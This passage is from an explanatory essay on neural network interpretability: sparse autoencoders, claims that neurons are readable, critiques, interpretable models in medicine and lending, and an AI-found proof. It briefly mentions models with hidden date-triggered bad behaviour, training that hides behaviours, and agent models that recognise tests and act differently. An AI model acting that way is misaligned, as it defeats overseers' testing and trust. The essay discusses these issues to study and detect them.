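The first term penalises poor copies of *x*. The second penalises long explanations, so most entries of *f* are zero for any one input. In the example with four neurons, a successful autoencoder would have six entries, one for each concept, and a photograph of a cat would activate only the cat entry. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic used this method on a small language model, and many of the entries were much easier to name than the model's neurons.

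The copy is imperfect, however. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much a language model's predictions worsen when an autoencoder's copy replaces the original numbers at one point in the model. The predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Studying a circuit means replacing the numbers at several layers, which may worsen the predictions further. The copy may also leave out the very thing a researcher is looking for.

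The entries have not always been useful in practice either. Latent Space, a podcast about AI engineering, discussed cases where ordinary classifiers trained on a model's raw activity were better at detecting invented facts or harmful intent. The method also assumes that each concept has one direction of its own. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, "rabbit" in a vision model covers several directions, with the ears in one place and the face in another, so an autoencoder may split the concept into pieces.

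### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom in* and by then worked at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew his earlier reading of this evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that researchers can study most neurons directly, in language models too. He calls the essay informal and its argument a working hypothesis.

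Cammarata argues that the cat and car neuron detects a V shape. Gao (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, explains that earlier feature visualisations were misleading because ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that the method tended to add whiskers and fur to its pictures, whatever the neuron detected. Cammarata's team adjusted the method to stay closer to the way real photographs activate the network. They also looked for the pictures that lowered the neuron's value most. Foxes' pointed faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat raised the value, while round faces, balls and wheels lowered it.

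Cammarata calls these two directions the neuron's poles. The hand-designed edge filter also has poles, giving 3 for an edge from dark to bright and −3 for one from bright to dark. The ReLU in that example discarded the negative value, but neurons in many recent language models pass on both positive and negative values.

"V shapes, not round ones" is a better description than "cats and cars" because it covers pictures that nobody had in mind when they first named the neuron. But people can find something in common between almost any two objects if they look long enough, so the description is worth keeping only if it correctly predicts the response to new pictures. The foxes and fireboats are good early evidence that it does.

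Cammarata also rejects the car circuit from *Zoom in*. If the network stored "car" in a combination of dog neurons, some later neuron would have to read that combination, and he found none that did. Gao reports that the supposed dog neurons respond to any object that faces the camera and looks the same on both sides. Their output goes to separate circuits for cars and dogs. Cammarata writes that the car circuit was the only such circuit he ever saw and he knows of no second published example.

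Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining. He trained InceptionV1 with architectural changes, introduced since 2014, that help the deep layers of image networks learn. He kept the network's size and training photographs the same, and judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. An equally large network avoided the earlier confusion, so lack of room can't have caused it. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the cause, neurons in the smaller versions should mix unrelated concepts, but he found that they represented broader concepts instead. For example, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for different kinds.

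The 99 to 100% figure applies to the improved network. When Cammarata retrained the original design, its deep layers were still messy, though he thinks even those neurons had only spread into neighbouring concepts. He calls this recursive generalization and compares it to a branch growing smaller branches. In a language model, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs had nothing in common.

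### From 2% to 90% in three years

The essay's figures for language models are startling beside those of 2023:

| Year | Model | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A one-layer language model at Anthropic | How clear a neuron seemed, from 0 to 14 | Median neuron scored 0 |
| 2023 | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Share of neurons with a good automatic description, on the most generous measure | About 1.7% |
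| 2026 | Qwen3-32B, from Alibaba | Share of poles with one main job | About 90% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Share of poles with two related jobs | About 7% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Share of poles not yet understood | About 2–4% |

Cammarata credits better tools and newer models, but the definitions also changed. The OpenAI project, which he had started, measured how well a written description predicted a neuron's activity. The 2026 audit, which he calls preliminary, tested whether a pole has one main job, often with small related offshoots. The result depends on what the researcher counts as one job and how weak a response must be to ignore. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata says the percentage shifts with these choices and should serve only as a rough guide.

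Counting poles instead of neurons also makes a difference. In models such as Qwen3-32B, a neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, *g* and *u*, and its activation is

*a* = SiLU(*g*) × *u*

where SiLU is a smooth version of the ReLU. If *g* is 3 and *u* is −2, the activation is about −5.7. A neuron could have one clear job when *a* is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, and both poles would count as clean. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons are clean on both sides. Even that would be vastly more than anyone expected in 2023.

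### Do the descriptions work?

The strongest support for the essay came a month later from Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Such a model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of them.

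They first set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest responses, which are also the easiest to describe. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss was roughly proportional to the computation used in training raised to the power −0.05. By that rule, a model trained with about 56% of the computation would have a 2.9% higher loss. This is a noticeable drop in performance, though far smaller than Bushnaq's estimate for autoencoders.

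Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, which they tested in three ways:

- Another model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong responses with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.
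- A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The comparison with random text is the easiest of these tests to pass. Few random passages mention Colorado, so "fires on Colorado" would score well even if the neuron also fired on Utah. Replacing the neuron's activity is a much harder test, because a vague description would produce activity of the wrong strength at the wrong words. The researchers found that most neurons have one function, or one that matters far more than the rest, but they accept that some are truly polysemantic.

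*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a similar conclusion by looking at how neurons affect the output. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 responds to questions about two seemingly unrelated topics, password cracking and the Gospels. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, once for the program John the Ripper and once for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description based only on the neuron's inputs had not mentioned John. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

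### More neurons to read in larger models

Even if every neuron had an accurate description, someone would still have to combine them. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model needs for each token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. The study covered 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed 21.5% of its neurons and the smallest needed 37.9%, so the share falls with size. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, and the number needed therefore rises about twentyfold:

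| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

A complete account of one token in the largest Gemma 3 model would thus have 286,000 entries, though each might be perfectly readable. The study also qualifies Goodfire's own figure. Tigges and colleagues kept about 7.8% of the activations in the chosen experts but left untouched a shared expert, which handles every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert, it found that their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, though 12% would be enough if they were chosen better.

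The study's title goes beyond what it measured. Cammarata mainly claimed that neurons have clear functions, not that a model uses few of them at once. A model could use hundreds of thousands of neurons for each word even if they all had clear functions. inneratom-ai plans to test his 90% figure separately.

Neurons are also only part of a language model. Each layer reads from and adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. In Qwen3-32B, this list has 5,120 numbers, and about 1.6 million neurons write to it. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) therefore expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where space is much scarcer, but not in the neurons. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, told Cognitive Revolution that no single tool would be enough. He expects researchers to need other methods for the residual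 stream and for attention, the step that moves information between words.

### Can 90% and 0.01% both be right?

The essay drew sharp criticism within days. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that made the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports his objection that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of the workings of leading models, and complained that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

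Potts's objection is less fair now than it was in October, because the companion paper quantified much of what had been a hunch, at least for one model. But he was right that most of the work of explaining a network remains after its neurons have been named.

Hilton's figure need not contradict Cammarata's, because the two can measure different things. Under Bushnaq's measure, researchers would replace an entire model with their explanation of it and run the explanation. If it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a ten-thousandth of the computation, 0.01% would be a reasonable measure of how much they understood, even if 90% of the poles had correct names. Similarly, a person could know nearly every word in a legal contract and still be unable to say who would win a dispute over it.

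Cammarata accepted part of the criticism. He said that some people had taken his claims too far, that the news was not a full solution, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

### Explaining a behaviour

To explain why a network does something, researchers must trace a path from the input through the network's neurons to the answer, then show that changing the path changes the answer. They have done this for parts of image classifiers. The curve circuit explains how InceptionV1 detects curves, and the car circuit explains why one neuron responds to cars. To explain a complete classification, such as "sports car" instead of "taxi", researchers would have to trace the path from the pixels to the class score. Cammarata says that the improved InceptionV1 is the first network of any real size that he feels he mostly understands, so it may now be possible to explain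 many of its answers this way.

Explanations of language models cover individual cases. When Shone and Dunlap traced how Llama recalls facts, they usually had to change many neurons to make it get a fact wrong. No single neuron held the fact, but the neurons involved mostly represented related concepts, so a person could still follow the recall.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, then tried using neurons for practical problems. By comparing a model's neurons before and after extra training, an auditor could find behaviours that the training had hidden in it. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to study "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of deleting it. An ordinary test could have missed this, because hiding and deleting the knowledge would both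 lower the score on questions about hacking. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

These successes mostly concern behaviour that researchers already knew about or had planted. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether Goodfire's descriptions would hold for gibberish, for attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, or for patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A useful explanation should also predict more about a model's behaviour than a person could guess from the prompt. For example, a person can predict, without inspecting any neurons, that a model asked about Denver will write about Colorado.

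### Ruling out a fault

Ruling out a fault means checking every path that could lead to it, so knowing what each neuron detects is not enough. A neuron that detects plain blue areas is harmless in itself, but the network that recognised aeroplanes by their blue padding went wrong because of how it used such information. With a small, readable image classifier, researchers could in principle follow every strong connection into "aeroplane" and look for inputs that have nothing to do with aircraft. Nobody has yet used this approach to certify that a complete classifier has no shortcuts.

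The gaps are far larger for language models. Qwen3-32B has about 3.3 million poles, so the 2 to 4% that Cammarata's team did not understand would be roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles. Tigges and colleagues found that removing weak activations had little effect on average, but it could still have a large effect on a few inputs. They also describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second function involving tornadoes, which a check of the neuron's most common uses would probably miss.

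Testing can't fill these gaps when a fault is rare enough. If a model does something disastrous on one request in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of revealing it, yet it would happen once, on average, in a service that handles a billion requests. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. No test would trigger the behaviour unless somebody thought of the date. Hilton argues that methods that use a model's internals are more promising than testing from outside, because they might estimate the chance of such an event before it happens. His team's experiments used language models with one to four layers.

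## Did accuracy have to cost understanding, and when is an unexplained system good enough?

If nobody can rule out faults by reading a large network, people who need a dependable system can either use a model simple enough to read or trust the network because it does well in tests. Choosing the simpler model seems to mean giving up accuracy if the most accurate models are always the hardest to understand, as many researchers have assumed.

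### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, an American research project tested machine learning for deciding which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. Each model estimated a patient's risk of dying. Neural networks were the most accurate, reaching an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Logistic regression is a standard method that gives each input a single weight, and the project still chose it for use on patients.

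*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why. In that project, a readable model of if-then rules linked asthma to a lower risk of dying because patients with asthma had received intensive care. The networks had almost certainly learned this too. The researchers could have fixed that fault, for example by retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they worried about faults they didn't know of. If pregnant women had also received extra care, a network might have advised sending them home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern as well, but the researchers could see it and correct it by changing one weight.

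Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. They used an additive model:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ⱼₖ(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₖ)

Here *p* is the probability of death. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve showing how one input raises or lowers the risk, and each *f*ⱼₖ is a heatmap for a pair of inputs. The model had 46 curves and 10 heatmaps, and a doctor can look at all of them. The computer makes a prediction by adding up one patient's values from the curves and heatmaps. The total starts at about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. Being 86 years old adds 0.35 and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1, so the total becomes −0.85 and the risk rises to 30%.

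The researchers compared this model with others, both on pneumonia deaths and on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single inputs only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
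| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The table leaves out the 1990s networks, but Caruana and colleagues put them about 0.02 above logistic regression on this pneumonia dataset, for a score of roughly 0.86, so the additive model came within about 0.01 of them. The much larger gap, between 0.86 and 0.77, came from a different dataset, and they did not report trying the additive model on it.

The curves also revealed patterns that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk of death, probably because those patients also got care sooner. Caruana wrote in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that the old network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too. Nobody knew, because the rule-based model had not learned it. So the 1990s researchers were right to suspect that the network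 had other faults.

Learning these patterns improves a model's test score, since the patients in the test set received the same extra care. Caruana (2022) noted that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer, who wants to know which patients will die under usual care. A doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen without that care. The AUCs in the table measure how well the models predict deaths under usual care, and repairing the asthma curve would probably lower the score.

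The hospital readmission model has 4,456 curves and heatmaps, so it is readable only in a weaker sense. For each of three patients, Caruana and colleagues listed only the six terms that added most to the patient's risk, such as 19 hospital stays in the past year. An additive model calculates its prediction by adding such contributions together, whereas SHAP estimates them after the fact.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

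The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wants people to stop explaining black boxes and use readable models instead, at least for decisions that seriously affect people's lives. The argument of Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, has four steps:

1. People need to know how such a model works, so that they can find its errors and combine its predictions with other information.
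2. A separate explanation cannot provide this reliably. If it matched the black box in every case, it could replace it.
3. When the inputs already mean something, as age and income do, readable models are usually about as accurate as black boxes.
4. So nobody should use a black box for such a decision if a readable model does equally well.

Rudin supports the first step with COMPAS, the secret program in the Loomis case. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, so a judge has to allow for that separately, and Rudin suspects many judges don't know this. COMPAS also requires more than 130 pieces of information. If each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that a form contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%.

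The second step is too strong because, although it applies to explanations that try to imitate a whole model, such as TREPAN's trees, it doesn't apply to explanations of a single decision. It can be true that $1,000 less debt would have changed a lender's decision, even though that explanation can't replace the model. Rudin replies that the smallest change needed to alter a decision differs from person to person, and that such an explanation still doesn't help anyone weigh facts the model ignores.

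For the third step, Rudin compares COMPAS with a list of three rules that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20, or
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
- of any age with more than three earlier offences.

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. CORELS finds the list that minimises

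share of training examples it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, another rule must reduce error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS found the best one in under a minute. That list's rates of correct and false predictions were similar to those of COMPAS.

This shows that the courts did not need a secret program, but it is weaker evidence about whether they needed a complex one. As Rudin acknowledges, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it would probably be readable if the company published it. A better comparison is a 2018 credit-scoring contest whose organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize, and readable models did as well as the black boxes on the contest's data.

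Readability can even improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the best and worst algorithms differed by at most 1%. But when the team could see what a model had learned, they found mistakes in the data and wrong assumptions about it, and correcting these helped more than changing the algorithm.

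### Many models that fit equally well

Rudin uses the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose accuracy is close to the best, to explain why an accurate model can be simple. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. When data are limited and noisy, this set may be large and its members may work in very different ways. Rudin argues that a large, varied set probably includes at least one model that people can understand.

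Suppose a bank has 20 facts about each applicant and wants a score based on only five. There are 15,504 ways to choose the five. If just one choice in a thousand gives a score within a percentage point of the best black box's accuracy, the bank has about 15 short scores and can use the one its staff find most sensible.

The argument gives a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. A task might have billions of accurate models, all of them complicated. Rudin claims only that large sets of accurate models often contain simple ones. Having so many accurate models also leads to what D'Amour and colleagues called underspecification, where equally accurate networks behave differently in new conditions. This is another reason to prefer a readable model, because a person can check which rule it uses.

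Rudin proposes two possible laws. The stronger would ban a black box from certain decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. The weaker would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The weaker law would be easier to follow, since a company can't prove that no equally good readable model exists but can publish the results of a serious attempt to build one.

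### Tables, photographs and text

Rudin's third step is most convincing for tables of data, where deep networks long had no clear lead. In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues compared methods on 45 such datasets, and ensembles of decision trees were still ahead of deep networks. In 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues published a new version of TabPFN, a transformer that learns from millions of artificial tables and can then make predictions for a new table without further training. It beat carefully tuned tree ensembles on tables of up to 10,000 rows. In TabArena, a comparison from the same year, such models were strongest on small datasets. On larger ones, other deep networks had caught up with trees when they had enough computing time and researchers averaged the predictions of several networks.

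A forest of hundreds of trees is also a black box, though, so comparing trees with networks doesn't settle Rudin's question. The answer depends on how much less accurate the best readable model is than the best black box, and TabPFN may have widened that gap on small tables. If a lender judges a million applicants a year, losing even half a percentage point of accuracy means 5,000 more wrong decisions.

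Interpretable models are harder to build for photographs, because a short list of rules about pixels would be useless. The business professor Theodoros Evgeniou told The Edge Malaysia (2021) that black boxes were by far the most accurate models for medical images, while the difference in accuracy on simpler datasets tended to be small. But researchers gave up less understanding when they switched to deep networks in 2012 than this suggests, since the earlier Fisher vector classifiers weren't interpretable either.

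Some researchers have tried to design image networks whose reasoning people can follow. Rudin describes a prototype network, which compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs it has learned to treat as typical. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers each resemble those of known clay-coloured sparrows. The score for each species is a weighted sum of these similarities. Rudin calls such networks approximately as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. When Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced the design in 2019, its accuracy on a standard set of bird photographs was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of the original networks.

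A concept bottleneck network first predicts properties that people have named, such as wing colour, and then uses only those to choose a label. If it gets the wing colour wrong, a person can correct it and see whether the label changes. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tested these networks in 2020 on bird identification and knee X-rays. An ordinary network identified about 82% of the birds correctly, and versions with a bottleneck identified between about 76% and 80%, depending on how the researchers trained them. On the X-rays, the bottleneck versions did no worse than the ordinary network. In 2023 Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues built a version for ImageNet whose top-1 accuracy was about 72%, compared with 76% for an ordinary network.

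These losses are small compared with the 9.8 points that separated the winners from the runner-up in 2012. But prototype networks are only partly readable. A person can see that the network rated two heads as similar but not why, because the similarity is calculated by an ordinary convolutional network, which nobody can read. In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that changes people can hardly see, such as those from compressing an image file, could alter which parts a prototype network rated as similar.

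Rudin's argument is weakest for text. A language model has to answer questions about almost anything, so there is no short list of meaningful inputs to build a score from. The leading models are all large networks that nobody designed to be easy to interpret. People who want their abilities have to accept a black box, at least until researchers understand much more of what happens inside it.

### Treatments that nobody could explain

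Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane worked out, in 1971, how it relieves pain. Lithium steadies people's moods, though nobody is sure why. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used examples like these to argue that doctors already rely on treatments they can't explain. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons used to remove the entire breast and the muscle beneath it because they believed that taking out more tissue would stop a cancer from returning. Trials later showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

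London concluded that when people know little about causes, careful testing is a better basis for trust than an explanation. He argued that regulators should approve a network for particular tasks on which it has proved accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular illnesses. He wrote that a general preference for simpler but less accurate models would be a "lethal prejudice", because some patients would die of conditions that the more accurate model would have found.

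Geoffrey Hinton made the same point on Twitter in 2020. He asked people to imagine having cancer and choosing between a human surgeon who cures 80% of patients and an AI surgeon that cures 90% but can't explain how it works. He then asked whether the AI surgeon should be illegal. At those rates, a ban would mean 100 fewer cures per 1,000 patients.

Rudin had already objected to a similar question, put to the audience of a debate at a 2018 machine learning conference by its organisers. She and the historian Joanna Radin argued that it was a false choice because it left out the option of an equally accurate robot that people could understand. This is a good reply where understandable models perform as well as black boxes. It is less persuasive for surgery, which depends on images, because nobody can assume that such a robot exists.

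The cure rate itself deserves a closer look. Suppose the AI surgeon cures 95% of patients with a common cancer but only 45% of those with a rare one, and the rare cancer made up a tenth of the trial:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

If the human surgeon cures 80% of each group, a patient with the rare cancer should choose the human. At a specialist hospital where 40% of patients have the rare cancer, the AI surgeon would cure only 75% overall. An explanation might reveal this weakness, but so would a trial if someone thought to report the two cancers separately.

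In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan doubted that interpretability should be a goal at all. People want it in order to achieve something else, such as avoiding discrimination, and there are often more direct ways to do that. A regulator who suspects a lender of discrimination can compare how the model treats similar men and women, without knowing how it calculates the score. Krishnan is right that this method is often better, but it only works for faults that somebody suspects. Nobody suspected the chest pain pattern until Caruana and colleagues saw the curve.

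London argued that the models in the pneumonia case correctly predicted who would die under usual care, and that the mistake was to use them for a different question. Caruana's remark about insurers is consistent with this. But the test that London's approach requires would be unethical. To measure how well a model predicts the risk to patients who stay at home, researchers would have to send some asthmatics with pneumonia home and count the deaths. Doctors who can read the model can instead use what they already know about asthma.

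Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, answered the charge of lethal prejudice on practical grounds. Doctors may prefer a system they can understand, and patients don't benefit from a system that doctors ignore. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time on their own. If they follow a 95% accurate black box for only half of their patients, they will be right 87.5% of the time. If they always follow a readable model that is 90% accurate, they will be right 90% of the time. Different numbers could easily favor the black box, though. In Jabbour's experiment, doctors who were shown a biased model's explanations still followed it too often.

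Testing a drug also differs from testing a network, because an aspirin tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, whereas a network's answers may change when a hospital buys a new scanner. Even drugs can fail in conditions that nobody tested. In the late 1950s, doctors gave thalidomide to pregnant women as a sedative and for morning sickness, although its makers had not properly tested whether it harmed unborn children. It caused severe birth defects in thousands of them. Better testing could have prevented this without anyone knowing how the drug caused the defects, so the case supports London's demand for tests as much as it supports his critics' fear that tests leave gaps.

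Whether an unexplained system is good enough depends largely on whether a person checks its results. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review, found compelling arguments against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### A proof that nobody had read

In mathematics, people can be sure a result is true without understanding why. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), Alpöge posted a four-page note but no paper. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Reading it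 at one line a second, without sleeping, would take more than six months.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

- Experts had carefully examined the formal statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people had run the code through Lean without errors.
- Two separate tools had confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
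- Several independent programs had accepted every step.

Only the first of these requires understanding any mathematics, and it concerns one short statement instead of 17 million lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a further check of nearly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results found no errors.

This way of justifying trust works for few networks. Unlike a test on a sample, a proof covers every case. The experts could also check that the formal statement matched the Riemann hypothesis as mathematicians understand it. But nobody can write a formal statement of what makes an X-ray show pneumonia, so a computer can check a diagnosis only against labels that people supplied.

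Knowing that a theorem is true can be useful even if you don't understand its proof. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast way to test whether a number is prime, but he could prove that it always works only by assuming a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude also proved that form, so Miller's test is now guaranteed to work.

Many mathematicians want more than this. Two months earlier, Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, had published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. It came three days after OpenAI announced a solution to another famous problem, concerning the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids, according to *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026). The medallists accepted that AI could solve major problems. But they called solving problems "only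 a tool and proxy" for understanding, and warned that AI companies were pursuing solutions at the expense of understanding.

Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign of progress, because people could hardly do it without new ideas that others could learn. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that a solution nobody can follow is "barely progress at all". Cohn adds that understanding matters in practice, because people who don't understand a subject usually ask the wrong questions about it and so can't simply get the answers they need from someone else or from a machine.

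Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disagreed with the medallists. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but pointed out that mathematicians have changed their minds about what counts as understanding. They already accept the classification of finite simple groups, even though its proof fills thousands of pages and no single mathematician can fully absorb it. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret what AI produces.

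The Riemann proof gives some support to both sides. Rubinstein started a guide for human readers with help from several AI systems. By 22 November it was 265 pages long but still relied on thirteen statements it didn't prove. Three days later, a shortened version of the Lean proof appeared, with about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Understanding may follow proof quickly, but somebody has to work out the explanation, and Cohn notes that mathematicians get less credit for clarifying a discovery than for making one.

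### Can people learn from a system they don't understand?

Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises the views of Mario Krenn, who researches AI for physics at the University of Tübingen. He expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can't understand, and considers this unacceptable because physicists aim to explain everything from first principles. But he thinks other tools, perhaps AI ones, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

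Been Kim of Google DeepMind and her colleagues tried to teach people concepts learned by the network in AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. They gave grandmasters puzzles that depended on those concepts, and the grandmasters got better at the puzzles without any explanation in words. The grandmasters' comments suggested that they had grasped some of the concepts, though it was hard to tell how completely.

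Chess suits this method because a player either finds the winning move or doesn't, and a program can supply any number of puzzles. Physics has no obvious equivalent, and physicists would not be satisfied with a colleague who could give correct answers but not justify them. Still, the grandmasters' progress suggests that people can learn some of what a network has learned, even when nobody can read it from the weights.

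### When testing is enough

London's position is sound for some systems and reckless for others. Tests can take the place of an explanation if these conditions hold:

- They measure what people want, such as whether patients survive, and not a label that stands in for it.
- The test cases resemble those in real use, with separate results for groups that might differ, and someone keeps checking after conditions change.
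- There are enough cases to reveal the rarest failure that matters.
- The system doesn't behave differently when it is being tested, and nobody is trying to trick it.
- Nobody needs the reasons for another purpose, such as contesting a decision.

We can quantify the third condition. If a system fails with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if an AI surgeon completes 3,000 operations without a certain kind of accident, we can be fairly confident that the accident happens less than once in 1,000 operations. Showing that it happens less than once in a million would take three million operations without one. A few hundred patients are enough to distinguish a 90% cure rate from an 80% one, but far too few to rule out a rare disaster.

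A program that puts urgent X-rays at the top of a radiologist's pile could meet all five conditions. The radiologist still reads every scan, and the hospital can measure how long urgent patients wait. A model that decides loan applications fails the last condition, however accurate it is, because applicants in Europe have a right to be told the reasons. Language models that act as agents often fail the fourth, since some recognise tests and others try to trick them. The pneumonia model fails the first condition, and no ethical trial could fix that.

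Where the conditions are not met, a readable model may be worth some loss of accuracy. How much loss is acceptable depends on the decision, and Rudin's weaker proposal would at least make the size of the loss known. A hospital could then compare, for instance, a network with an AUC of 0.86 and a model with an AUC of 0.858 whose 56 graphs its doctors can check in an afternoon.
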